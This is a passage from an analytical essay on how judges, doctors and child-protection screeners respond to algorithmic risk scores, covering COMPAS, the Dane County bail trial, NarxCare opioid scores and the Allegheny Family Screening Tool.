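Roggensack, concurring in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, complained that the majority sometimes used "consider" and "rely" interchangeably, and insisted that judges may consider a score but not rely on it. An appeal court would struggle to tell which a judge had done. Loomis's judge later said that he had used the score to corroborate his own findings and would have imposed the same sentence without it. That may well be true, but a judge who had deferred to the score could say the same.

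There is little direct evidence on whether such warnings change sentences, and Loomis's case is discouraging. His report already contained a warning that COMPAS should not determine how severe a sentence is or whether an offender is incarcerated, but the judge still mentioned the score.

A standard warning is the same for every defendant, so it may make judges more sceptical of scores in general and lower the adherence rate, but it does not help them identify which scores are wrong. The warning about Wisconsin's population could have been more useful if someone had done the missing study and told judges which groups the tool's scores were inaccurate for.

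### A randomised trial in Dane County

The best evidence on how judges respond to a score they are free to ignore comes from bail hearings, also in Wisconsin. Between 2017 and 2019, researchers ran a randomised trial in Dane County of the Public Safety Assessment, which had replaced Kentucky's checklist in 2013. The tool uses age and nine facts about criminal history to rate the risk that a defendant will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula then turns these ratings into a recommendation for either cash bail or a signature bond, under which the defendant pays nothing upfront.

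*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai and colleagues, 2020) describes the trial, in which a court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived. Each case's number determined whether the judge saw the assessment, so the assignment was effectively random. The judge could accept, modify or ignore the recommendation. In every case, the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and a defence lawyer sometimes described the defendant's job, family and time in the community.

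Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed interim data on 1,891 cases. They knew the tool's recommendation for every case, including those where the judge did not see it. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

| | Recommendation hidden (943 cases) | Recommendation shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge agreed when the tool recommended a signature bond | 510 of 599 (85%) | 543 of 613 (89%) |
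| Judge agreed when the tool recommended cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| Judge agreed overall | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge set cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Judges agreed with the tool in 70% of cases without seeing its recommendation. Showing them the recommendation raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. Most of the agreement would have occurred anyway, so the adherence rate of 75.5% could, on its own, wrongly suggest that judges relied heavily on the tool.

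The share of defendants given cash bail hardly changed. As in Virginia, the tool seems to have made decisions harsher for some people and more lenient for others. Judges made mistakes at the same rate with and without the recommendation. A mistake here means setting cash bail for someone who would have behaved well on a signature bond, or giving a signature bond to someone who then missed court or committed a crime.

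The selective labels problem hides the first kind of mistake, but randomisation still makes it possible to compare the total number of mistakes in two groups. Suppose there are two comparable groups of 100 defendants, and in each group the same unknown number *H* would behave well on a signature bond. In the first group, the judge gives signature bonds to 75 people, of whom 60 behave well and 15 do not. The judge has wrongly set cash bail for *H* − 60 people and wrongly given 15 a signature bond, a total of *H* − 45 mistakes. In the second group, the judge also gives 75 signature bonds, but 62 people behave well and 13 do not, so the total is *H* − 49. The second group has four fewer mistakes, whatever *H* is. In Dane County, the corresponding difference was close to zero.

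Griffin, Danser and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the trial in *Abbreviated Summary of Final Report*. They found that the decisions of the court commissioners who ran the hearings shifted modestly toward the recommendations, with no corresponding change in defendants' behaviour.

A trial of this kind may not show what would happen if judges saw the score in every case, because they might come to trust it more or learn to skip it. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data in simulations to show that a trial's design can change the effect it measures.

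### When judges do worse than the score

Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that the tool, deciding alone, would have made significantly more mistakes than the judges about missed court dates and new violent crimes, mainly because it would have set cash bail for more people who did not need it. This result seems to favor human judgment, but it is hard to reconcile with Angelova and colleagues' study of mid-Atlantic bail judges, 90% of whom did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

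Part of the disagreement may come from what each study compared. In Dane County, the tool recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while judges set it in about 25%. Ben-Michael and colleagues judged the tool by its recommendations, so a cut-off that was too strict counted against it even if it ranked defendants well. A more lenient cut-off might have made the tool look considerably better. Angelova and colleagues held release rates equal, so the cut-off doesn't affect their comparison, which tests only whether judges or the risk score are better at choosing whom to release.

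Angelova and colleagues therefore have the better test of judges' skill at picking out exceptions, and their findings are strong evidence against treating frequent overrides as a sign of healthy oversight. The few judges who beat the algorithm used facts it lacked and were less prone to overreact to striking events. Skill at overriding seems to exist but is rare, so a rule that encouraged all judges to override more would mostly add overrides by judges who are bad at it.

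The usual reply is that judges have aims that the score does not measure, as in Virginia. A researcher who counted only reconvictions there would have marked every lenient sentence for a high-risk 20-year-old as a likely error, although the judge may have known the risk and decided that the defendant deserved less punishment.

This reply works better for sentencing than for bail. A sentence can serve retribution or rehabilitation, while the main legal grounds for detaining someone before trial are the risks of missing court and committing crimes, which bail tools predict. Other concerns can still matter at a bail hearing. Stevenson and Doleac expect judges to be reluctant to jail teenagers there too, and a judge may worry that a defendant will lose a job or a home. An override for such reasons could look random to someone measuring only misconduct. But overreacting to striking events would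 be a mistake on almost any view of what bail is for, so other aims probably explain only some of the judges' poor results.

*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2025) examined how another motive, concern about legitimacy, affects judges' use of pretrial scores. Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four criminal courts around the country and observed 50 hours of bail hearings, according to TechYes' *Pretrial risk assessment algorithms research* (2024). The judges told him they used scores to get through lower-stakes cases quickly. They used them selectively, so the same judge could rely on a score in one hearing and disregard one in the next.

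If this pattern is common, a single adherence rate combines two very different habits, and neither depends much on whether the score is right. A judge hurrying through a minor case is unlikely to notice that the score is wrong. The stakes may still be high for the defendant, since even a few days in jail can make someone lose a job.

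## Prescription monitoring: a required database check that comes with a risk score

In most American states, the law requires doctors to open a patient's drug record before they prescribe an opioid, and in many of those states a private company's risk scores appear on the same page. Doctors may disregard the scores, just as judges in Virginia and Wisconsin may disregard a defendant's. But doctors have more reason to worry about the consequences, because they can lose their licence or go to prison over prescriptions, while judges can't even be sued for damages over a sentence.

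### What the law makes a prescriber open

A prescription drug monitoring program is a state database to which pharmacies report the controlled drugs they dispense, such as opioids, sedatives and stimulants. A doctor can look up what a patient has received, when and from whom. One purpose is to expose "doctor shopping", in which someone gets the same kind of drug from several doctors who don't know about each other.

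At first, many states let doctors decide whether to check the prescription database. *Hassle Costs versus Information* (Alpert, Dykstra and Jacobson, 2022) describes Kentucky's 2012 mandate as a landmark. Most states have since required prescribers to check the database before prescribing a controlled drug. Some of these requirements come from statutes and others from regulations.

Prescription monitoring laws generally require prescribers to check the database but let them decide whether to prescribe. The duty to check does not oblige them to act on the risk score. These laws resemble West Virginia's bail rule, which requires nothing more once the score is in the file.

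The page varies by state. Each state's administrator can turn on alerts for patients who pass a threshold, such as a number of prescribers or a daily dose, according to Bamboo Health's *NarxCare Application Overview* (2023). These alerts draw attention to a patient but don't recommend anything.

Bamboo Health's NarxCare software turns the database record into charts and scores. The company's *NarxCare User Manual* (2024) tells doctors that opening the record through NarxCare can satisfy their legal duty to check it. The scores appear only if the state's administrator has enabled NarxCare. Hospitals can also display the scores in their own systems, sometimes beside the patient's height, weight and allergies, as Buonora, Axson and colleagues (2023) report in *Paths Forward for Clinicians Amidst the Rise of Unregulated Clinical Decision Support Software*.

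Counts of the states that use NarxCare vary widely. *The Rise of Clinical Decision Support Algorithms in Pain Management 2009–2024* reports that 52 of 54 monitoring programs have adopted it, while Bamboo Health's *NarxCare Frequently Asked Questions* lists more than 20 states. The company also runs the underlying databases for more than 40 states and territories, not all of which use NarxCare, so some of the higher counts may mistakenly include those that use only the database.

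### How the scores work

NarxCare gives each patient separate Narx Scores for opioids (which it labels "narcotics"), sedatives and stimulants. Each runs from 000 to 999. The first two digits compare the patient's use with that of other people in the state's database, and the last digit is the number of active prescriptions of that type.

The calculation is simple. For opioids and sedatives, the software counts the patient's prescribers, pharmacies, total dose and days on which prescriptions from different doctors overlap. It does this over the last two months, six months, year and two years, converts each count to a percentile-style rank from 0 to 99, and averages the ranks over the four periods. It then takes a weighted average across the measures. The manual works through an opioid score for one invented patient:

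| Measure | Average rank | Weight | Rank × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribers | 77 | 1 | 77 |
| Pharmacies | 61 | 1 | 61 |
| Opioid dose | 84 | 3 | 252 |
| Sedative dose | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Overlapping days | 57 | 2 | 114 |
| **Total** | | **8** | **504** |

Dividing 504 by 8 gives 63. The patient has two active opioid prescriptions, so the last digit is 2 and the score is 632. About 1% of patients score 600 or more.

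Very different patients can get the same score. A patient who gets a high dose from one doctor and a patient who gets small doses from many doctors can both score in the middle of the range. The manual also describes a man with back pain who saw 17 prescribers in a year and scored 671. It notes that a clinic with rotating staff could produce such a record. The doctor has to read the prescriptions to find out why the patient got that score.

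A fourth number, the Overdose Risk Score, also runs from 000 to 999. The company built it by fitting a standard statistical model, logistic regression, to the records of more than 5,000 people in a Midwestern state who died of unintentional overdoses between 2013 and 2016, and 500,000 patients who did not. A history of medication for opioid addiction has the most weight of the score's ten inputs (about 30%), followed by high-risk prescriptions such as fentanyl patches (19%), being male (16%) and the number of pharmacies used (10%).

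These weights have some odd results. Seeking treatment for addiction raises a patient's score, although the score does not count depression, past overdoses or lung disease. In one of the manual's examples, a 56-year-old man whose only controlled drug in the past year was one testosterone prescription scores 320, entirely because of his age and sex. The weight on sex is also hard to reconcile with the company's statement that it matched the two groups by age and gender, since matching normally removes most of the difference that sex could make.

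The overdose score appears on the screen under an arc that shows where it falls on the scale, with the label "below average", "average" or "above average". "Above average" applies to anyone above the 75th percentile of a reference population of about 3 million patients, so it covers a quarter of that population. Bamboo Health suggests that doctors look at the Narx Scores early in the appointment, which means that many doctors will see the scores before they have formed their own view of the patient.

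### What the required check did in Kentucky

Researchers know much more about the effects of the database check than those of the scores. Databases that doctors may choose whether to check have generally done little to reduce prescribing. Studies of mandatory checks more consistently find a reduction, typically of 8% to 18% in the opioid dose prescribed per resident.

Alpert and colleagues wanted to know why mandates work. A check gives the doctor information about the patient, but logging in, searching and reading also take time and trouble, which they call a "hassle cost". Either the information or the hassle could reduce prescribing. They had reason to suspect the hassle, because older schemes that made doctors fill in paper prescriptions in triplicate had been highly effective, while the first electronic databases, which required almost no effort from doctors, had minimal effects.

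The study compared emergency department visits in Kentucky with visits in states that had no mandate, using commercial insurance claims. Emergency patients can't choose a doctor known to prescribe freely, and the doctor has seldom met them before, so the database is likely to contain information that is new to the doctor. More than a quarter of adult patients in the sample received an opioid after their visit.

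To separate the two effects, the economists looked at patients who had not filled an opioid prescription in the previous six months. Nothing in the database should make a doctor less willing to prescribe to them, so any fall in their prescriptions must come from the hassle of checking it. Both effects apply to patients who had recently taken opioids. Suppose, with invented numbers, that prescribing for back pain falls by 4 percentage points among patients without a recent history and by 6 points among those with one. If the search is equally annoying in both cases, 4 of the 6 points come from hassle and the other 2 from information.

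With this method, Alpert and colleagues attribute 69% of Kentucky's decline to hassle and 31% to information. By this estimate, most of the decline would have occurred even if the records had contained nothing useful to doctors. The information still had an effect, as the largest declines were among patients whose records showed doctor shopping or very high doses.

The hassle of searching the database also improved the choice of patients. Among people with no recent opioid use, prescribing did not change for conditions that clearly justify an opioid, such as fractures, but fell sharply for conditions that usually don't, such as low back pain. Doctors apparently did the search when they thought the patient needed the drug. Patients did slightly better over the following year, with fewer return visits to emergency departments among those with no recent opioid use. However, the claims data don't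 measure pain, so they would not show whether patients who went without opioids suffered more.

The 69% attributed to hassle probably includes some effect of fear as well. A required search reminds doctors that the state keeps a record of what they prescribe, which could discourage them from prescribing even when the search takes no time. Alpert and colleagues expect this effect to be small because the database existed before the mandate.

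Buchmueller, Carey and Meille studied the same mandate in 2020 using the database's own records. According to Alpert and colleagues' summary, some doctors who had rarely prescribed opioids stopped prescribing them, apparently because registering with the database and using it was too much trouble for a few prescriptions. The records did not cover people who had never received an opioid, so the researchers could not tell how much of the effect came from the hassle and how much from the information.

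Both studies measure the effect of the database check, not the NarxCare score, so they cannot show whether the score makes doctors prescribe more carefully or only more nervously. One of NarxCare's selling points is that it puts the record inside the software doctors already use. That makes searching easier, but it also removes some of the hassle that caused most of the mandate's effect in Kentucky. Alpert and colleagues warn that such integration could weaken the mandates unless better information makes up for it.

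### How well the overdose score predicts

Bamboo Health reports that the overdose score had a precision of 77% in the state where the company developed it. Precision is the share of flagged patients who had the outcome. A doctor could easily make the serious mistake of concluding that about three in four patients with a high score will overdose.

The figure depends on how common overdose deaths are in the sample. Let *r* be recall, the share of deaths that the score flags. Let *s* be specificity, the share of other patients that it correctly leaves unflagged, and let *b* be the share of all patients who died. Then:

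precision = *rb* / (*rb* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *b*))

The manual gives a recall of 71% and a specificity of 79%. These figures produce a precision of 77% only if half the patients in the sample died. In the development data, about one in 100 had died. With 5,000 deaths and 500,000 other patients, the score would correctly flag 3,550 people and wrongly flag 105,000, so its precision would be about 3%.

Even when a score has low precision, a doctor might reasonably use it to offer naloxone, which reverses overdoses, to 100 people in order to reach the three who will need it. But the low precision makes the score a poor reason to take medicine away from any one of those 100.

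The manual also reports a test in a second state, with data from 2017 to 2023. The percentages below are calculated from its counts.

| Overdose Risk Score | Share who had died, development state | Share who had died, second state |
|---|---|---|
| 0–199 | 0.06% | 0.4% |
| 200–299 | 0.3% | 1.4% |
| 300–399 | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| 400–499 | 3.7% | 1.7% |
| 500–999 | 12.4% | 1.7% |

The company chose how many survivors to include in each sample, so the percentages are not real-world risks, but they can be compared within each column. In the development state, the share rises steeply with the score. In the second state, the share is higher for scores above 200 than for scores below it, but beyond that it hardly varies with the score.

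By the same counts, a randomly chosen patient who died has a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor about 84% of the time in the development state but only about 58% in the second state, no better than Virginia's sentencing checklist. The second state's sample had only about 400 deaths, 30 of them in the top band, so the result is uncertain. A decline would not be surprising, though, because the company fitted the model to deaths from 2013 to 2016, and illicit fentanyl, which pharmacy records don't show, has since driven much of the epidemic.

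Bamboo Health nevertheless reports a recall of 75% and a specificity of 73% for the second state, but the counts in its own manual don't match these figures. To catch 75% of the deaths, a doctor would have to flag everyone with a score of about 300 or more. That group would include 20,000 of the 31,200 survivors, which makes the specificity about 36%. The company may have used another method, but the manual does not describe one.

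Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026) also tried to rebuild the score in *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring and the need for transparent AI regulation*. They took the inputs from the company's 2023 documentation and trained models on California's monitoring database and a large set of insurance claims. The models' precision ranged from 0.01 to 0.32, compared with a benchmark of 0.75 taken from the company. The researchers suggest that the company may have used undisclosed inputs or processing steps, or that information about the outcome may have leaked into its training data.

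Most of the gap arises because the outcome was much rarer in the California and claims data than in the benchmark sample. The benchmark's recall of 57% and specificity of 81% again imply a sample in which half the patients had the outcome. Only about 1% did in the California data, and about one in nine did in the claims data. At those rates, the company's recall and specificity would give a precision of about 3% and 27%. Wang and colleagues' basic logistic regressions had a precision of about 2% and 20%, which is somewhat worse, but the difference is far smaller than the one between 75% and 2%.

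Wang and colleagues' models also predicted outcomes other than overdose death. The California data do not record overdoses, so they used the start of medication for opioid addiction instead. In the claims data, they used diagnosis codes for opioid-related harm. They acknowledge these limits and don't claim that NarxCare's scores are incorrect. Their study is good evidence that the advertised precision would mislead a doctor in ordinary practice, but weak evidence that the company's model could be better.

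Some independent evidence supports the score. McElfresh, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms*, found three public studies, covering patients in Ohio, Indiana and Michigan, in which the score somewhat predicted opioid-related outcomes, about as well as simpler lists of warning signs. Buonora and colleagues examined the study that the company cites for its claim that NarxCare improves outcomes. That study compared Narx Scores with patients' answers to a substance-use questionnaire and did not measure overdoses. It found 17% false positives and 13% false negatives. People in severe pain and people who were disabled, retired or widowed were the most likely to have misleadingly high scores.

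Even a score that predicts well could do harm if doctors respond badly to it. McElfresh and colleagues found that nobody had tested NarxCare's effects on patients or prescribers. They contrast it with STORM, which the US veterans' health service built for its own patients. STORM displays a risk score next to suggested ways to reduce the risk, and doctors are supposed to review the cases of the highest-scoring patients. The health service evaluated STORM's use in randomised studies. NarxCare has had no equivalent of these studies or of the Dane County trial.

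### What a prescriber fears

Doctors consult the database about their patients, but the authorities also use it to monitor doctors. *Dosing Discrimination* (Oliva, 2022) describes how the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), the federal agency that polices controlled drugs, searches monitoring data for doctors who appear to prescribe too much. The consequences can include a criminal investigation, losing permission to prescribe controlled drugs, arrest and prison. State licensing boards can also discipline doctors.

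In *Ruan v. United States* (2022), the most important recent ruling for doctors, the Supreme Court held that once a doctor shows authority to prescribe controlled drugs, prosecutors must prove that the doctor knew or intended that the prescriptions in question were unauthorised. An honest mistake about what a patient needs is therefore not enough for a conviction.

Buonora and colleagues consider the ruling reassuring, but report that many clinicians have abruptly cut or stopped opioid prescriptions anyway. This is understandable, because *Ruan* concerns what prosecutors must prove at trial, and an investigation can badly harm a doctor even if it never leads to a trial. A licensing board can also act without a criminal conviction. A high score on the screen could help a prosecutor argue that the doctor knew something was wrong, although a doctor who had written down good reasons for prescribing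 would have a strong answer. Some state monitoring laws protect prescribers from civil claims if they use the data in good faith, but these laws cannot stop a federal investigation.

*Vigilant Algorithms and the Contagion of Risk in Automated Opioid Risk Assessment* (2026), an ethnographic study based on interviews, clinic observation and an examination of the software, suggests that doctors attach these worries to the scores. Doctors felt that their reputations and careers depended on their patients' scores. The researchers call this contagion. They also argue that the score merges the danger to the patient, the doctor's liability and harm to society into a single number, so a doctor who looks at it may be thinking about any of the three.

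Some of the physicians refused to use the scores, some anticipated them, and some domesticated them, which roughly means fitting them into their own way of working. None could escape the scores completely. This kind of study is good at uncovering reactions that prescribing data would miss, but it can't establish how common each reaction is or how many prescriptions changed as a result.

### Does the score push doctors to refuse?

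Oliva argues that it does. The law requires doctors to check the record, and law enforcement uses the same data to look for overprescribers. Prescribing to a high-scoring patient puts the doctor at personal risk, and refusing is usually much less risky. So doctors have an incentive to cut doses, stop prescriptions or drop patients, even when their clinical judgment is to continue. In Kentucky's bail courts, a recommendation to release may have made leniency less risky for judges, whereas a high score here would make prescribing riskier for doctors.

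If Oliva is right, a doctor who thinks the score is nonsense might still defer to it, because an investigator may one day ask about it. Better training in the score's limits would not help such a doctor much.

Refusal can endanger the patient, and the doctor who refused may never hear about the harm. Buonora and colleagues note that forced dose reductions and abandonment by a doctor are associated with a higher risk of overdose, possibly because some patients turn to illegal drugs.

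One well-known case shows how a wrong score can persist when nobody checks it. Maia Szalavitz's 2021 investigation for *WIRED*, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, describes a woman called Kathryn whose gynaecologist stopped treating her because of NarxCare. Her record included her dogs' prescriptions, which pharmacies had filed under her name. A short conversation might have cleared this up.

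Oliva also argues that the scores do the most harm to patients who already struggle to get care. This is plausible for the inputs that the company confirms it uses. Poor and rural patients may have to use several doctors and pharmacies because no single one is reliably available, and people with complicated illnesses may also need several. Buonora and colleagues cite a study in which 20% of the patients who met a common definition of doctor shopping had cancer.

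Bamboo Health disputes her claim that the algorithm draws on criminal records and histories of sexual trauma. It says that NarxCare has never contained such data and that its analytics do not use race, insurance or method of payment. But the *NarxCare Product Sheet* (2019) told customers that the data for its predictive scores "may include" medical claims and criminal justice data. Both statements can be true if the company advertised a feature it never activated. The 2024 list of inputs includes none of these data, so this part of Oliva's criticism does not apply to the score the manual describes.

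More broadly, the company replies that the score is only meant to inform doctors. It says the overdose score is not a prediction of whether a patient will overdose or an instruction about treatment, and should never be the sole justification for providing or withholding a drug. The decision remains with the doctor. A patient who thinks a doctor has wrongly refused a prescription can complain to the state's medical board, so refusing carries at least some risk for the doctor.

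The company has not always kept this distinction so clear. The 2019 product sheet described "Predictive Risk Scores" that calculate a patient's risk of overdose and addiction. Bamboo Health's *NarxCare Fact Sheet* (2023) advertised that the score helps doctors identify patients who need a lower dose, but also stated that it gives no directive. McElfresh and colleagues found user guides that recommended particular actions for particular score ranges, which comes close to turning a prediction into a recommendation.

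Even taken at face value, the company's reply describes how it wants doctors to use a high score and doesn't address Oliva's concern, which is what a doctor risks by ignoring one. A ban on using the score as the "sole" justification is also easy to satisfy, because a doctor who wants to refuse an opioid can nearly always name a second reason. Wisconsin's courts have the same difficulty when they try to tell whether a judge considered a COMPAS score or relied on it.

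But Oliva's argument also has a gap. Doctors were cutting opioid prescriptions under pressure from regulators, insurers and the DEA even without a score, and a doctor who reads the raw record can see the same pharmacies and doses. To show that the score itself causes refusals, researchers would have to compare similar patients whose doctors did and did not see it. The ethnography makes her account of doctors' motives more credible, and published cases show that some refusals follow a high score, but it is unknown how many of those would have happened anyway.

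### An unsettled place in device regulation

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could require the company to produce better evidence. The agency regulates medical devices, including some software, but federal law exempts certain tools that support clinical decisions if doctors can independently review the basis for their recommendations. Oliva argued in 2022 that the FDA already had the power to regulate NarxCare and should use it. Buonora and colleagues wrote that the agency's guidance that year seemed to support this view, but they knew of no review that had followed.

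NarxCare's regulatory status was still unclear in February 2026. Wang and colleagues write that it has avoided premarket review, although FDA guidance treats software that produces a risk score for a disease or condition as a device. The company insists that its overdose score does not predict overdoses, and the guidance gives that claim some legal importance.

Federal policy has meanwhile moved towards faster adoption of medical AI. An executive order of January 2025 told agencies to clear away obstacles to AI development. Later that year, the White House published an AI Action Plan that proposed supervised settings in which developers could test health tools. Wang and colleagues see these policies as an opportunity to demand evidence for products like NarxCare. Such a test would be most useful if it recorded what doctors intended to prescribe before seeing the score, and what happened to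 the patients they then refused.

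## Allegheny County: a child protection score that triggers an investigation by default

Doctors decide how to respond to a high NarxCare score. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, a high enough score on a call to the child protection hotline leads to an investigation unless a supervisor agrees to close the call. The county has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to produce these scores since August 2016. The software fault that let researchers identify wrong scores occurred in the tool's first years.

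### What the score predicts

When a teacher or neighbour reports a concern about a child, a call screener takes down the details, looks up the family in the county's records and recommends whether to investigate. A supervisor then approves or changes the recommendation. The tool shows both of them a risk score from 1 to 20. Each score covers 5% of past cases, so a child who scores 20 is in the top 5% for risk.

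The first version used two regressions. One estimated the chance that the child would be removed from home within two years if the county investigated. The other estimated the chance that someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not. The software scored every child in the call on both and displayed only the highest score. If one child scored 9 for removal and 12 for a new report, and a sibling scored 17 and 15, the screener saw 17.

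Allegheny County's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019) explains that the software collected over 800 variables about the people named in a call, 112 of which affected the score. The variables covered earlier contact with child protection, criminal history, mental health treatment and public benefits. The developers left out race but warned that other inputs, such as criminal history, are closely correlated with it. Since late 2018 the tool has used a different form of regression that predicts only removal, and it no longer counts public benefits.

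Allegheny County's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm" within two years. But the model uses removal to stand for harm, and removal is decided by caseworkers and a court. The model therefore counts a child they removed needlessly as a bad outcome and misses a child who suffered at home without anyone stepping in.

### A default that the county chose

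Pennsylvania law requires the county to start investigating within 24 hours, whatever the score, if a report alleges abuse or severe neglect as state statutes define them. Such reports made up 17% of the total in 2015. The law lets the county decide whether to investigate the rest, which mostly allege less severe neglect, and the score matters only for them.

County policy makes investigation the default for high scores. Under the original rule, a removal score of 18 or more for any child put a "mandatory screen-in" flag on the call. The screener could still recommend closing the call, but a supervisor had to approve the decision, and the county documented and reviewed each override. The county now calls this the High Risk Protocol. It applies when at least one child is 16 or younger, and the screen displays the protocol's name instead of a number.

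Supervisors already sign off on every call, so the main burden the flag adds is that they must explicitly overrule it and leave a record for review. Staff face no such requirement when they investigate too much. In 2018 the county added a Low Risk Protocol that recommends closing some calls, but a screener can investigate them without special approval.

Staff also learn about their mistakes unevenly. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, report that screeners did not normally find out what happened to a family after their decision. The rare exceptions involved a child's death or near-death, when staff might learn that they had wrongly closed a call. Screeners were not told when an investigation upset a family and found nothing.

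The developers set the cut-off to capture as many cases of death or near-death as possible. It covered 60 of 123 past calls about children who at some point died or nearly died, and 24% of all calls. The developers used these cases to indicate which families were at high risk, not as deaths the tool would have prevented. The incident happened more than 50 days later in only 18 of the calls, and the developers treated that interval as the minimum for calling an incident preventable.

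Of past calls that scored above the cut-off, 22% led to a child's removal to foster care within two years, compared with 2% of low-risk calls. Staff had already investigated 75% of the high-scoring calls without a score, so the default could change the decision in at most a quarter of them.

### A fault that hid most of the flags

The fault occurred because the live database queries returned zeros for some parts of a family's history. De-Arteaga and colleagues re-analysed the data in 2022 and found that, between August 2016 and December 2017, the displayed score was too low in 53% of 10,946 calls, too high in 24% and exactly right in 22%. Most errors were small, but near the cut-off even a small one could remove a flag.

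| | Flag displayed | No flag displayed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct score called for a flag | 891 | 1,958 |
| Correct score did not call for a flag | 41 | 8,056 |

More than two-thirds of the calls that should have had a flag did not get one, so for most of its first 17 months the county's default did not apply to most of the families it was meant to cover.

The original 2020 study by De-Arteaga and colleagues used a slightly different sample of 11,802 calls. Staff investigated about 45% of all calls both before and after the launch, probably because the county had a limited number of investigators. Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) also found no overall increase. But staff changed which calls they investigated. They investigated 71% of the calls that should have been flagged based on their correct score, up from 58% before the launch.

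The flag cannot explain all of that rise, because most of these calls did not display one. Many still displayed a high score, and staff may have responded to that. De-Arteaga and colleagues also suggest that the tool's arrival made staff pay more attention to family history in general.

Staff investigated only 66% of the calls that displayed a "mandatory" flag, and 57% of those that displayed one in error. They were somewhat more willing to override a wrong flag than a right one, although both required a supervisor's approval.

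Staff did much better with scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher for investigation, compared with about 30% of the others. Investigators later opened a case for more than half of the understated calls that staff had sent them, compared with 15% of the rest. The investigators had not seen the score, so this is good evidence that the extra investigations were warranted.

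But in the same band, staff investigated calls with overstated scores about as often as correctly scored ones. They visibly corrected overstated scores only at the top of the scale.

One likely reason is that screeners can spot a score that is too low more easily than one that is too high. If the software replaced three earlier investigations with a zero, a screener who opened the family's file would see all three and realise that the family's history was worse than the score implied. When a score is too high, the screener has to treat the lack of anything alarming in the file as evidence that the score is wrong. Fear of blame also makes screeners more reluctant to dismiss a high score than a low one, since wrongly closing a call can end in a child's death.

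### How much correction the figures show

The measure of oversight is the share of wrong outputs overridden minus the share of correct outputs overridden. Staff overrode 43% of wrong flags (100 minus 57) and 34% of all flags. Since few flags were wrong, the share of correct flags overridden must be close to 34%, so the measure for flags is roughly 0.09.

This number is small and could easily be zero. The 2022 data contain only 41 wrong flags. If the 2020 study had about as many, the often-cited finding that staff resisted wrong flags rests on a few dozen telephone calls, and the margin of error on the 57% is roughly 15 percentage points either way.

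The re-analysis also compared wrongly flagged calls with similar calls that had no flag. It found signs that staff investigated the flagged calls more often, and that those investigations less often led to services or a reopened case. These results did not meet the researchers' threshold for statistical significance, so they treat them as a hint of automation bias. This is compatible with the earlier result, because staff may have resisted wrong flags more than correct ones and still followed them too often.

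The evidence is far stronger for missing flags, because there were 1,958 of them. In the 2022 data, staff investigated about 77% of calls that should have had a flag, whether or not it appeared, and about 49% of calls that should not have had one. If investigating an unflagged call counts as an override, the measure is the difference between these rates, about 0.28.

Staff deserve somewhat less credit than that figure suggests, because a missing flag is not a recommendation to close the call, and many of these calls still displayed a score of 15 or 16, high enough to cause concern. But the difference within the 11-to-15 band suggests that staff did not rely on the displayed score alone. The 2020 study also found that, among calls that should have had a flag, staff were just as likely to investigate when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

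Disregard for the tool cannot explain these results either, because staff began choosing different calls after August 2016.

### What "wrong" means here

In these studies, a score counts as wrong if it differs from what the software should have displayed, regardless of whether it predicted the family's outcome correctly. A correctly calculated 19 for a family that never needed help counts as right, and a screener who closed that call would count as having overridden a correct flag.

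The studies therefore show that staff could recover information the computer had lost, but not that they can tell when a properly calculated score is misleading about a particular family, which is what most people hope for from a human in charge. The fault was close to the easiest possible test, because the correct history was still in the screener's records, where an attentive person could find it. If the records had been wrong, for instance because they linked a child to a stranger's arrests, the score and the screener's judgment would both have been wrong.

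The fault was also not random, because it affected families with some kinds of history more than others. Calls that it scored too low may have sounded more serious on the telephone for reasons that neither version of the score captured. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge this. How staff recognised these families is therefore less clear, but the investigators' later decisions still suggest that staff picked the right ones.

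### Did the tool or the staff narrow the racial gap?

About 13% of the county's residents are Black, but about half of the calls involve a Black child. Rittenhouse and colleagues studied 79,725 calls from 2010 to 2019 in which staff could choose whether to investigate. Before the tool launched, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a call about a Black child than one about a white child. The gap shrank by 3.3 points after the launch. Among calls with the highest scores, 18 to 20, it shrank by 6 points, from 9.2 to about 3.2.

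The gap in removals within three months also narrowed, by 1.7 points, or about half. To rule out other changes in the county as the cause, the researchers used investigations required by state law as a comparison group, since the tool could not affect whether those took place. The estimate is only weakly significant, but a simpler before-and-after comparison gave a similar result. The change was again concentrated among cases with the highest scores.

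A default can narrow a gap by leaving less room for discretion. Suppose staff investigate 80% of high-scoring Black families and 70% of high-scoring white families, and a default raises the shares to 88% and 85%. The gap falls from 10 points to 3, although staff investigate more families of both races. Something like this seems to have happened in Allegheny County, where Rittenhouse and colleagues find signs that the tool mostly added investigations of white families at high risk of removal, whom staff had previously been more likely to pass over.

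Whether that is an improvement depends on what the extra investigations achieved. The share of calls that staff closed and that were followed by a child's removal from home within six months fell from 1.5% to 1.2% for white children and from 3.0% to 2.7% for Black children. But among the highest-scoring calls, more investigations ended without a removal. The researchers argue that missing a child in danger is much worse than making an unneeded visit, and that high-risk families may benefit from services even if the child stays at home. Both points are reasonable, but an investigation can also frighten a family, and the study does not measure that harm.

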